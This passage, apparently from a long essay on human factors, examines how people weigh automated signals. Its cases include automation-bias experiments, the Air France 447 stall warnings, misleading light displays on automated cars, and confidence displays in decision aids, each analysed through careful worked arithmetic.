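These findings are well supported for quick judgements of size and position, but applying them to alarms and advice is an extrapolation. An alarm usually gives a yes or no rather than a quantity that a person can average with another. Judging an alarm is also slower and more deliberate, and depends on what the person knows about the machine. Körding and colleagues note that similar statistical principles explain some deliberate reasoning about hidden causes, and suggest that the brain may use similar mechanisms for both kinds of judgement. This makes the model worth testing on alarms but doesn't show that it applies to them.

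People also handle probabilities badly when they reason deliberately, as the experiments with physicians and on probability matching showed, so the idea that people look for causes probably carries over better than the exact weights do. When a warning contradicts everything else a person can see, they may conclude that it concerns something hidden or that the warning device is faulty. Some drivers in Manchon's simulator reached the first conclusion when the cockpit light turned orange for no reason. (Pedestrians face a similar choice when an automated car's light and its motion disagree.)

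### When agreement means little

Agreement between instruments is reassuring because independent instruments are unlikely to make the same error at the same time. If two equally precise instruments have independent errors, averaging their readings halves the variance. If their errors are correlated, the variance of the average is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

where σ² is the variance of each instrument and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 0.9σ², so averaging reduces it by 10 per cent instead of 50. Adding more instruments of the same kind hardly helps. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8, no number of them can bring the variance below 0.8σ².

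Instruments that share errors agree more closely. If each instrument has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 1.41 when their errors are independent and 0.63 when the correlation is 0.8. Someone who judges instruments by how well they match will be more reassured by the correlated pair, even though it deserves less confidence. If that person also assumes those errors are independent, a range they think is 95 per cent certain to contain the true value will contain it only about 86 per cent of the time.

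When two displays take their readings from one faulty sensor, they agree but are both wrong. At the middle threshold, 16 per cent of the bearing alarm's warnings are true. If a second alarm of the same quality, with independent errors, also sounds, the chance of a real fault rises to 78 per cent. If the second alarm only repeats the first one's reading, the chance stays at 16 per cent, although the operator still hears two alarms.

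It is harder to establish whether people allow for shared sources. Ernst and Banks, and Körding's team, assumed independent errors in their models, so their experiments don't show what people do when errors are shared. *The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical* examined how people judge a bar's orientation by sight and touch. The researchers reasoned that if both senses depend on the same internal estimate of gravity, using them together should help less than the standard rule predicts. Such a shortfall would be evidence that the cues overlap, but not that people know about the overlap and lower their confidence to match.

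The Royal Majesty's officers apparently did not allow for the possibility that their instruments shared a sensor when they relied on the autopilot's alarm. We can't tell from one crew how common this mistake is. But operators can avoid it only if they know how their instruments are connected, because two matching displays look the same whether or not they share a sensor.

### Following an aid against the instruments

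Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid too readily, neglecting or discounting other evidence. It causes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an aid with people who had none. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They tracked a moving target with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. There were 100 of these events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid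 could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

In terms of the cue model, the instruments had no variance, so a student who had read them should have given the aid no weight. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter of students followed all six. The aid also failed to announce six real events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18.

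In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students with an automated aid did better over the whole session than those without one, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7, according to the NASA report. The study's abstract, however, states that people without an aid outperformed those with one, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the study as a warning about cockpit design. The aid added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and led to about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Using the aid is therefore worthwhile if all errors are equally serious, but not if it tends to fail on the most dangerous events.

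Students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions even though they undertrusted it overall. On average, they thought 82 per cent of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They therefore did not follow the wrong instructions because of a general overestimate of the aid.

The students' opinions of the aid correlated with some of their errors. Those who believed it gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44), and students who felt it relieved them of responsibility made more (0.66). Skitka's text describes the first relationship as the opposite, but the printed correlations support the reading given here. The students gave these opinions after the session, so they may partly have been explaining what they had already done.

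Skitka considers two explanations for commission errors. People may look at the other instruments but give them too little weight, or they may act on the aid's instruction without looking. Only the first is a mistake in combining signals. Telling people how accurate each instrument is might correct it, but would do little for those who never look. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term over-reliance for a similar reason. They argue that it covers errors with several causes, and that the usual remedies, such as training and new procedures, don't address all of them.

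Skitka tested some of those remedies in a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no reliable difference, and neither did telling students that they must check every instruction. Teaching them specifically about omission and commission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

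Working in pairs did not help either. Across the experiment, students missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, they would both miss only about 10 per cent. Pairs may have done no better because both members relied on the same aid, so their errors were not independent. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, which may have kept them from watching the instruments.

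### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation agency, covers the crew's actions and the signals they received.

The A330 had three systems for measuring airspeed, which used tubes facing the oncoming air. Its flight computers normally used the middle reading and rejected any reading that differed too much from the other two. This protects against one faulty tube, but ice crystals can block several tubes at about the same time, and the BEA thinks this probably happened. The designers had included another check for such shared failures, triggered by a drop of more than 30 knots in one second.

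The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, while the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. On the left-hand display, the speed fell from about 275 knots to 60. The warning screen listed the consequences of the failure, but no message showed that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000.

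A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began repeating the word "stall" and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned the warning, and the pilot flying kept raising the nose.

About 15 seconds after the stall warning began, all three displayed speeds were valid and agreed, at about 185 knots. But the pilots had just seen the speeds fail, and other signals conflicted with the warning. Guidance bars on the main display had disappeared and come back, and now directed the pilot to raise the nose. The BEA suggests that their return made them seem more credible. The pilot may also have mistaken the noise of the air and the shaking of the aircraft for signs of flying too fast, and dismissed the stall warning as false, as crews in earlier incidents had tended to do.

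If so, the pilot made the kind of causal inference Körding describes and wrongly attributed the conflicting signal to a fault. But the investigators could not rule out that the crew never recognised the warning. Both pilots were under great pressure, and another warning tone had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began.

The stall warning stopped at about 2:11:45, just after the captain returned to the cockpit. By then the stall was much worse, and the wing was meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to work, so the computers treated their readings as invalid when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound. The designers intended this to prevent false alarms.

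When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose, the angle readings became valid again and the stall warning returned. Raising the nose silenced it. A pilot who judged each action by whether the warning sounded would have concluded that lowering the nose, the correct action, was causing the stall. The BEA writes that the pilot flying appears to have responded to the returning warning at least twice by raising the nose.

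Silence from the stall warning could therefore mean either that the wing was not close to a stall or that the stall was so deep that the computers could no longer measure it. The BEA believes that the repeated starts and stops made the situation harder for the captain to understand. It also concludes that by then it was doubtless too late to regain control, so the 60-knot limit can't explain why the aircraft stalled or why the crew did not respond to the first 54 seconds of warning. The causes it lists include the pilot's control inputs, the crew's failure to connect the lost speed readings with the right procedure, and their failure to recognise the stall. Neither co-pilot had trained in flight for unreliable speed readings at high altitude.

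According to the aviation magazine Flying, the BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds. Designers could keep the warning active at all speeds, but this would cause more false alarms. Or they could keep the low-speed cutoff and add a separate message when the stall warning is unavailable, so that pilots would not take its silence to mean they were safe.

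## Automated vehicles and pedestrians: lights that disagree with motion

A pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of an approaching car may have under three seconds, much less time than the pilots of flight 447 had. Most pedestrians also have no training in what the car's signals mean.

Pedestrians judge cars mainly by speed, distance and whether they are slowing down. When these cues leave doubt, usually at low speed and close range, pedestrians look for eye contact or a wave from the driver. An automated car may have nobody at the wheel, so designers have proposed external displays to replace those gestures. A common design is a band of light on the bodywork that pulses when the car is going to yield. Other designs use text or symbols, and one Mercedes concept car projects a crossing onto the road.

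A pedestrian can read both an automated car's display and its movement. The display can signal a stop before the car visibly slows. This lets people cross sooner, but they cannot yet confirm the signal from the car's movement.

### A light that came on when the car did not stop

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens when the display is wrong. Sixty students and university staff walked around a room-sized simulation of a single-lane street at the University of Leeds. Each person faced 50 approaching cars, which came round a blind corner at 30 miles per hour (48 km/h) and either braked to a stop or drove on.

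A bright white band on the car pulsed in three quarters of the trials in which the car stopped. The band stayed dark in the other quarter and whenever the car drove on. For half the participants, the band lit up one second before the car began braking, and for the other half, one second after. All participants were told in the consent form that a lit band meant the car was yielding, and that a car with an unlit band might or might not stop.

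In the 37th and 50th trials, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept its speed and reached the participant about 2.8 seconds later. Before the first of these failures, each participant had seen the light 18 times in the main trials, and it had been right every time.

Some participants behaved in ways that the team considered unrealistic, such as walking out in front of cars that were not stopping. The team excluded seven people who were on the road, or already across it, in more than 6 of the 18 trials in which the car drove on. Five were from the late-light group and two from the early-light group, leaving 25 and 28 people. The 18 trials included the two failures, so the exclusions depended slightly on the behaviour under study. However, the team reports generally the same results for all 60 participants.

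At the first failure, 19 of the remaining 53 people, or about 36 per cent, were on the road when the car passed. Some were more than a metre into it, where the car would have hit them. Others stepped out when the light came on and then retreated, so the share who followed the light at first was higher than 36 per cent. In the 12 earlier trials in which the car drove on with its light off, participants were on the road in 4 of 636 encounters. The timing of the light made no difference at the first failure: 10 of the 28 people used to an early light were on the road, as were 9 of the 25 used to a late one.

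Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial. Average ratings fell to between 1.6 and 2.4 at the failures. They recovered almost at once after the first failure, but not completely. Over the next 12 trials, the early-light group trusted the car less than before, while the late-light group's drop was small enough to be due to chance. The question was about the vehicle's behaviour and appearance, so a very low score may reflect a bad encounter more than a lasting change of opinion.

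Kaleefathullah and colleagues had predicted that people used to an early light would be easier to mislead, but at the second failure none of the 28 people in the early-light group were on the road when the car passed, compared with 5 of the 25 in the late-light group. The team suggests that an early light leaves time to pause, check that the car is braking and still cross early, while people with a late light would lose the light's benefit by waiting. However, both groups entered the road later after the first failure, so extra caution alone can't explain the difference.

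The timing of the light also differed in the failures. In ordinary trials, the early light came on when the car was about 46 or 56 metres away, and the late light at about 21 or 31 metres. In the failures, the light came on at 38 metres, which was later than the early-light group expected and earlier than the late-light group expected. Kaleefathullah and colleagues call their explanation speculative and want the result replicated.

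A car that is working properly could cause the same mistake. It might light its band because it is going to stop for somebody further down the road, and a pedestrian standing nearer could think the signal is meant for them.

### Why people follow the light

A car's movement does not immediately contradict a false light. In Kaleefathullah's ordinary trials, the car braked at 2.2 or 3.0 metres per second squared. One second after braking begins, such a car is only 1.1 to 1.5 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. This difference is very hard to see from 25 metres away, and *From Visions to Reality* (Lau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reviews research suggesting that people are poor at detecting acceleration by eye. In Körding's experiment, people treated a large conflict between cues as a sign of separate sources. Here the conflict between light and motion is tiny when the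 pedestrian has to act, and becomes obvious only when they may already be on the road.

People have behaved more cautiously in smaller and slower encounters. In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019), 18 people wore a virtual reality headset and met an automated car 12 times. A green walking figure on the front meant the car would stop, and a yellow hand meant it would not. For nine people, the symbol was wrong in the ninth encounter. Some of them saw the hand on a car that stopped, and others saw the green figure on a car that drove on.

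All nine participants waited. Those who saw the hand stayed on the pavement even after the car had stopped, and said the hand was why. Holländer and colleagues conclude that people take displays into account. But those who saw the green figure ignored it and relied on the car's movement. The nine decisions fit a simple rule of waiting if either the display or the car's movement is against crossing.

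About a third of Kaleefathullah's participants did not follow this safe rule. Holländer's car travelled at 30 km/h and took about 4.7 seconds to cover the distance from where it appeared, so participants had more time to see that it was not slowing. But only four or five people faced each kind of contradiction, so the difference could have other causes.

Trust in the display and confidence in the whole car both dropped in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. This dip is the evidence that the failure did harm. The paper also reports significant differences between the two groups in confidence and perceived safety, but these don't show harm, because the group that saw the failure gave the higher ratings over all 12 trials. The failure left little impression, since seven of the nine participants said afterwards that the car had behaved as they expected.

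Larger studies have used videos. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians* (2022), 149 people watched cars and buses approach. Some vehicles displayed a light that signalled yielding but kept moving at a constant 30 km/h. Participants felt safer with this false light than with no light. In *Highly automated vehicles' implicitly and explicitly communicated intents to interact with pedestrians* (2026), Oehl, Nordhoff and colleagues repeated earlier experiments from Germany, Japan and Singapore with Dutch and British participants. People in all five countries relied too much on the light when it contradicted the car's movement, though to slightly different degrees.

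By contrast, a 2020 experiment by Dey and colleagues using a real car found that when the car's light and movement disagreed, people's willingness to cross depended mainly on the movement. But Dey's participants only reported their willingness, and the video studies also relied on ratings. Kaleefathullah's experiment is the best evidence of the danger because its participants actually walked, although they knew that the cars could not hurt them.

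### Light and braking in a real vehicle

Lau and colleagues had 43 people cross in front of a real van on a test track in Braunschweig, Germany. A hidden driver controlled the van, but participants believed it drove itself. They wore ear muffs so they could not hear the electric motor slowing the van. The van approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 metres away, except in two trials when it drove past. It braked either gently from 27.5 metres away or more firmly from 20 metres.

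A band of cyan light under the windscreen was off, steady or pulsing. Steady light meant only that the van was driving itself. Pulsing light meant the van would yield, and the pulsing always began at 27.5 metres. It therefore began at the same time as the gentle braking but 0.9 seconds before the firm braking.

Lau and colleagues timed each crossing from the start of braking and found that people set off sooner when the van braked late. But when the van braked late, the timing also started 0.9 seconds later. The table instead shows times measured from the moment the van was 27.5 metres away. It also shows the van's speed when the average participant set off, assuming the van slowed at a steady rate.

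| | Seconds until people set off | Van's speed at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| No light, early braking | 3.06 | 11 km/h |
| No light, late braking | 2.84 | 11 km/h |
| Pulsing light, early braking | 1.96 | 18 km/h |
| Pulsing light, late braking | 1.98 | 19 km/h |

Without a light, people set off once the van had slowed to about 11 km/h, whichever way it braked. With the pulsing light, they set off about two seconds after the pulse began, whichever way it braked, while the van was still moving at 18 or 19 km/h. On average, people seem to have waited for the van to slow by a certain amount when it showed no light, and to have responded largely to the light when it showed one. Seven of the 43 set off before the late-braking van had begun to slow.

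The mismatch between light and braking lowered people's trust, even though they crossed just as soon after the pulse. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.84 when the pulse and the braking began together and 5.23 when the braking came later. Without a light, it was 5.14 with early braking and 5.00 with late braking. The light therefore added 0.70 points when it matched the braking but only 0.23, about a third as much, when the braking lagged by less than a second.

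The experiment shows a trade-off in these displays. A display saves pedestrians time when they act on it before the car's movement confirms it. The clearer and more reliable the display, the more reason they have to act early and the less reason to keep watching the car. If the light is then wrong, they miss the car's movement, the one signal that would reveal the error, or see it too late.

### "I am braking" and "I intend to yield to you"

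A display can show what the car is doing (a state message) or what it is going to do (an intent message). In *Should automated vehicles communicate their state or intent?* (2024), a laboratory study from Dresden, participants watched videos of an approaching car, seen from the kerb, and indicated when they would start to cross. The car's display meant either "I am braking" or "I intend to yield to you".

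Both displays helped people recognise that the car was going to yield. But a car may brake for other reasons, such as a bend or a queue ahead, and participants repeatedly took the braking message as an offer to let them cross. They drew the wrong conclusion from an accurate message, as the operators at Three Mile Island did from the relief valve light. Participants rated the two displays similarly for user experience, so asking people which design they liked would not have exposed the problem.

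A display that stays off can also inform people. In the Dresden videos, both unlit displays drew attention to the car's failure to yield. How much a pedestrian should infer from the absence of a light depends on how many cars have displays. In each set of 12 ordinary trials in Kaleefathullah's experiment, the car stopped in eight and lit its band in six of those. A participant who saw no light by the usual moment should have lowered their estimate of the chance of a stop from 67 per cent to 33. If every yielding car had used its light, the estimate should have dropped to zero. If only one car in twenty had a display, and pedestrians couldn't tell which, it should have dropped only to about 66 per cent.

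The meaning of an unlit car will therefore change as displays spread. In *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from Dresden, Eisele (2025) found that experience with displays changes how pedestrians behave towards ordinary human-driven cars, and that the size of the effect depends on how common the displays are. Someone who has learned to wait for a light may hesitate when a driver stops to let them cross.

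A steady light caused a similar problem on the test track. It correctly indicated that the van was driving itself, but people thought the van's behaviour was less safe with the steady light than with no light. They had learned that a pulse meant yielding, and Lau and colleagues suggest that people waited for one when the light stayed steady. A separate signal that the vehicle will not stop could remove this doubt. In *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs*, 25 people watched videos of cars that signalled this explicitly or implicitly, and both designs worked better than no display.

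An intent message avoids the confusion about braking but creates another about who it is for. The message applies only to the car displaying it, not to a car in the next lane. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) tested this in virtual reality on a multi-lane road. A yielding message from a car in one lane misled some people about the car in the other, and messages that addressed the pedestrian misled people more often than messages about the vehicle. People made this mistake less often when the car in the other lane also had a display.

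Passengers' gestures may add a third signal, which can contradict both the display and the car's motion. A front-seat passenger who raises a hand to greet a friend may appear to be telling a pedestrian to stop. A hand swipe to control an augmented-reality headset or the car's menus may look like an invitation to cross. A human driver's wave is useful because the driver controls the car. The passenger of an automated car may have no control over it, and pedestrians cannot easily tell.

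Trust fell sharply after the car in the Dresden study failed to yield. People soon crossed as readily as before, but their trust took longer to return, which shows that pedestrians may go back to relying on a car before they trust it again. Trust recovered more slowly than in Holländer's experiment.

### Timing the light to the braking

Lau's results favour starting the light and the braking together. People trusted that combination most, and it leaves no gap in which a pedestrian could set off after the light comes on but before the car brakes. But in Kaleefathullah's study, better timing in ordinary encounters did not protect anyone at the first failure, and people used to a light that came on after the braking began did worse at the second.

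What switches the light on may matter more. If the car's software lights the band when it decides to stop, the light shows a command that the car may not carry out. If a sensor lights the band only when the car is slowing, Kaleefathullah's false signals could not occur, but the light becomes a state message, which people misread when the car is slowing for some other reason. A light that required both a decision to yield and measured braking would avoid both errors, although it would come on slightly later than a light based on the decision alone, and a car could still start to brake and then speed up.

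The most cautious option is to signal only after the car has stopped, as the display in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021) does. It shows a Japanese word meaning that the car does not move. After the pedestrian has crossed, the word blinks twice and the car drives off. The designers chose a statement about the car over a phrase such as "You go first" because they did not want the car to give orders for which somebody might be liable. This display can't lead anyone to step in front of a moving car, but it loses the time that an earlier signal would save.

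### Teaching people its limits

Even that display needs some explanation. Its designers point out that a pedestrian would not know what the blinking meant and might think the car had broken down and was signaling for help. Both Kaleefathullah's and Holländer's teams recommend teaching pedestrians how displays work and how they can fail.

Kaleefathullah's participants were taught a rule without exceptions, that a lit band meant the car was yielding. A more useful lesson would be that the light may be meant for someone else, so pedestrians should check that the car is slowing before stepping out. This lesson would give a specific cause, as the explanation about white trucks did in the Ulm experiment.

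Pedestrians do seem to learn from experiencing a failure. Among Kaleefathullah's participants, 36 per cent were on the road at the first failure and 9 per cent at the second, only 13 trials later. It is unclear how long this caution would last if hundreds of correct signals followed. A manufacturer can train the buyer of a car, but it has no similar access to the children, visitors and distracted people who will walk in front of the car. A display that is safe only for trained pedestrians is therefore a poor choice for a public street.

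### Whether motion alone is enough

The remaining option is to leave the display out. According to *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), pedestrians decide mostly by a car's speed, distance and rolling motion. Displays shorten a crossing by about one second, which may not justify their cost. With Lau's van, the savings were similar, at 1.1 and 0.9 seconds. Some experiments found no clear saving. In a field study by Clamann and colleagues, a display did not make people more willing to cross, although they said it was useful. Faas and colleagues tested a real car in 2020 and found no significant difference in when people set off.

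A rough calculation supports the sceptics. Suppose a display saves one second per crossing and gives a false signal once in a million crossings, and that 36 per cent of people step out when it does. One person would then step in front of a moving car for about every 2.8 million crossings, which would save 770 hours of waiting in total. Emergency braking would prevent some of the collisions, and people who had not just learned to trust the display might follow it less often. But false signals could be far more common than one in a million if they include correct signals meant for someone else. Saving time is a weak reason to fit a display, so the case for displays has to rest on preventing mistakes and hesitation that the car's motion would otherwise cause.

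In *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, Wilbrink and Oehl (2026) defend displays by arguing that pedestrians learned to read cars from human drivers, who often slow down early or edge forward in ways that others understand. Automated cars tend to brake more smoothly and later, and their braking isn't meant to communicate anything, so their movement can be harder to interpret. In their virtual reality experiment, 40 people stood in a shared space with automated cars approaching from both sides. Participants crossed sooner, felt safer and understood the cars with less mental effort when the cars had a light band than when they had no display.

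Simulated smart glasses worked better still. They drew the car's path on the road and, once the car began to brake, a white line where it would stop. Each pedestrian saw this only for the car that concerned them. But pedestrians would have to own and wear the glasses, and none of the experiment's 16 combinations included a false display, so it didn't test how people would react if the car drove through the line.

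Manufacturers can also address the problem with automated braking without lights, by programming the car to brake in a way that people can read. In research reviewed by Lau and colleagues, pedestrians preferred a car that began to slow at 25 metres to one that waited until 16, although they took longer to recognise that the earlier-braking car was yielding. Firmer braking is easier to see, but people may find it aggressive, so a manufacturer would have to find a pattern between gentle and firm. In Dey's experiment, people were most willing to cross when gentle or early braking came with a light. Eisele likewise concludes that displays should complement speed and distance, not replace them.

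The best place for a display may be a car park or shared space, where cars move so slowly that pedestrians can learn little from their movement. Errors there are also easier to correct. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 1.3 metres to stop from 10 km/h, but about 30 metres from 48 km/h, the speed of the car in Kaleefathullah's study.

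## Displays of how sure the system is

The light on an automated car is either on or off, although the software behind it often works with probabilities. A confidence display shows the probability itself, or a simpler version such as "high" or "low", for the case in front of the user. Designers have tried such displays in cockpits, in cars and in software that recommends a choice. They hope that people will follow the system when it is likely to be right and find another way to decide when it isn't. (Chatbots also express confidence in words, which raises problems of its own.)

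### What a single accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose an aid is right in 80 per cent of cases and its user, working alone, is right in 65 per cent. A user who knows only these two figures should follow the aid every time. But the aid may be right 95 per cent of the time on two thirds of cases and only 50 per cent on the rest. A display that separates the two kinds of case lets the user follow the aid on the first kind and decide alone on the second.

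| Right answers | 200 high-confidence cases | 100 low-confidence cases | All 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 130 | 65 | 195 (65%) |
| Always follow the aid | 190 | 50 | 240 (80%) |
| Follow the aid only when confidence is high | 190 | 65 | 255 (85%) |

The display adds 5 percentage points without any improvement in the aid or the user. The gain comes entirely from better resolution. In general, compared with always following the aid,

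gain = q(u − a)

where q is the share of low-confidence cases, u is the user's accuracy on those cases, and a is the aid's accuracy on them. Here the gain is one third of 65 − 50.

The user therefore needs a better option when confidence is low, such as their own judgement, a second test, a colleague's opinion or, in a car, slowing down. They may not have one, because cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. A user who is right on 75 per cent of high-confidence cases and 45 per cent of low-confidence cases is still right 65 per cent of the time overall. But if this user switched to their own judgement whenever confidence was low, they would get only 235 answers right, five fewer than by always following the aid.

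The stated confidence also has to track accuracy. If the software attached the "low" label to 100 cases at random, the aid would be right on 80 of them, while a user who decided those cases without its help would get 65 right. The total correct would fall to 225, or 75 per cent, so this display would be worse than having no confidence display.

Confidence figures can also rank cases correctly but be too high. If the display shows 99 per cent for the first kind of case and 80 for the second, a user who compares 80 with their own 65 will never switch and will gain nothing.

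Engineers measure this kind of mismatch with the expected calibration error. They group cases by stated confidence, find the gap between the stated figure and the share that was right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The gaps here are 4 points for 200 cases and 30 points for 100, so the error is about 12.7 points. A display with a low error isn't necessarily useful. An aid that showed its average accuracy, 80 per cent, in every case would have an error of zero, but its users would learn only that average.

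### Accurate labels with little to add

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested confidence labels together with explanations. In their study, 131 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and allow for route conditions such as rain. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. After each mission, students learned whether the software and their own decision had been correct.

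For 67 of the students, each recommendation came with a label. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90 per cent and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. Both figures were accurate, and each label appeared on half the missions.

For 100 missions, every student also saw a brief explanation of the advice, and for the other 100, a full one. The brief version showed how much weight the software gave to each factor. The full version added charts of the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. If the software had not accounted for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart.

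Students made better decisions with the full explanation than with the brief one. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 85 to 91 per cent among those without labels and from 87 to 91 per cent among those with labels. These rates imply that students chose the right vehicle on 82 or 83 missions in 100 with the brief explanation and on 86 or 87 with the full one. They also decided faster on average with the full explanation. But they rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice, 73 per cent compared with 72, although the charts contained the evidence they needed. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues that the paper describes, fuller explanations made people accept more wrong advice.

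The averages that Tatasciore and colleagues report for the two groups show that the confidence labels had no net effect, although students clearly used them.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 88% | 73% | 11.3 |
| "Somewhat confident" | 87% | 74% | 12.0 |
| "Highly confident" | 91% | 64% | 10.3 |

Students agreed with the software more often when the label was "highly confident", whether the advice was right or wrong. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong did not change. When the label was "somewhat confident", students behaved almost the same as those who saw no labels. The labels therefore seem to have encouraged agreement more than doubt, although this compares different groups of students.

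Weighted by the number of missions of each kind, these rates mean that students with labels were right on about 85 missions in 100 and students without them on about 84. The labels could hardly have helped much more. Students had been right 82 to 84 per cent of the time in practice missions without the software. Somebody who followed every "highly confident" recommendation and decided alone on the rest would have been right on 86 or 87 missions in 100. That is only two or three more than students managed without labels, which is a hard difference to detect. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to accurate labels, but weak evidence that labels are useless where users have more to gain.

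Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the benefit may also have been missing because the students had no other task. Someone with a second task has less time to check the advice and may depend more on the label, as some experiments with graded alarms found. They also describe two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. Showing the strength of the aid's evidence as a rating, a percentage or odds such as 39 to 1 did not improve their decisions either.

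### Pilots and an icing aid

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had more encouraging results with pilots who used an aid to make decisions about in-flight icing. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, some pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. Others had a graph showing whether its current confidence was high, variable or low, and they were less likely to follow the aid when it was wrong.

This aid was right in 89 per cent of high-confidence cases but only 25 per cent of low-confidence ones. Pilots commonly reported disagreeing with all low-confidence advice. This meant rejecting some correct advice, but if a decision has two possible answers, always doing the opposite of such advice would make a pilot right 75 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent.

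Pilots could reverse low-confidence advice without examining the evidence about ice any more closely, so the result doesn't show that low confidence made them more careful. Reversing the advice also worked only because the aid showed confidence below 50 per cent, which a well-calibrated aid for a two-way choice should never do. If its first choice is known to be right only 25 per cent of the time, it should recommend the other option. Tatasciore's students couldn't use this shortcut and had to solve the problem themselves, because doing the opposite of advice that is right 60 per cent of the time would have made them wrong more often than right.

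### Confident mistakes

People adjust their reliance on a system in response to confidence percentages as well as labels. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which participants accepted an AI model's predictions more readily when its confidence was above 80 per cent and were more sceptical when it was below 60 per cent. Their reliance had better resolution as a result, but whether this leads to better decisions depends on what people can do with the low-confidence cases and whether the percentages are accurate.

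Fregosi and colleagues studied what happens when displays of confidence are wrong. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right about 26 per cent of the time.

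On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence matched the outcome, meaning it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Its confidence did not match the outcome on seven puzzles and was medium on the other five. After seeing the AI's answer, participants improved by 20 percentage points on the matching puzzles and by 2 points on the mismatched ones.

Participants who had started with the right answer were more likely to give it up when the AI was wrong with high confidence than when it was wrong with low confidence. Low confidence also made the AI's right answers less persuasive, and participants who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it. That was probably a poor decision even without hindsight, because someone who is right 26 per cent of the time alone should accept low-confidence advice unless it is right even less often.

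The difference between 20 points and 2 does not measure the benefit of a well-calibrated display over a badly calibrated one, although Fregosi and colleagues describe it that way. Every participant saw the same mixture of labels, so nobody worked with a well-calibrated AI throughout, and nobody worked without labels. The matching and mismatched cases were also different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order.

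Their definition also judges each puzzle by its outcome, whereas calibration is a property of many cases together. In the worked example, the confidence figures of 95 and 50 per cent are exactly right. The aid is still wrong on 10 high-confidence cases and right on 50 low-confidence ones, so 60 of its 300 answers would count as mismatched. The experiment does show that people tend to accept a wrong answer when the aid's confidence is high, so even a perfectly calibrated display will sometimes mislead them.

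Overstated confidence may occasionally help. Fregosi and colleagues describe research by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have been. This could happen if people discount the figures they see. Tatasciore's students, for instance, rejected 9 per cent of the correct advice labelled "highly confident", and a stronger label might have persuaded them to accept more of it. But exaggeration would also make them accept more wrong advice, and users who discovered it would have reason to discount the figures further. Skilled users would also lose the accurate number they need to compare with their own ability.

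Software usually calculates its confidence from the same data as its advice, so if a sensor is faulty or an important fact is missing, the advice can be wrong while the confidence stays high. The Royal Majesty's autopilot alarm failed for a similar reason. Tatasciore and colleagues warn about cases in which the software lacks relevant information. A person's independent check matters most in those cases, but the students in their study rejected less of the wrong advice when it came with high confidence.

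### Drivers and inaccurate confidence

A driver with a confidence display has to decide whether to take over from the car, sometimes within seconds. In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong* (2026), published in *Accident Analysis and Prevention*, Myeongkyu Lee and Brandon Pitts tested twenty people in a simulated semi-automated car whose confidence display was not always accurate. The drivers made more correct decisions about taking over, and trusted the car more, when the displayed confidence matched the car's reliability.

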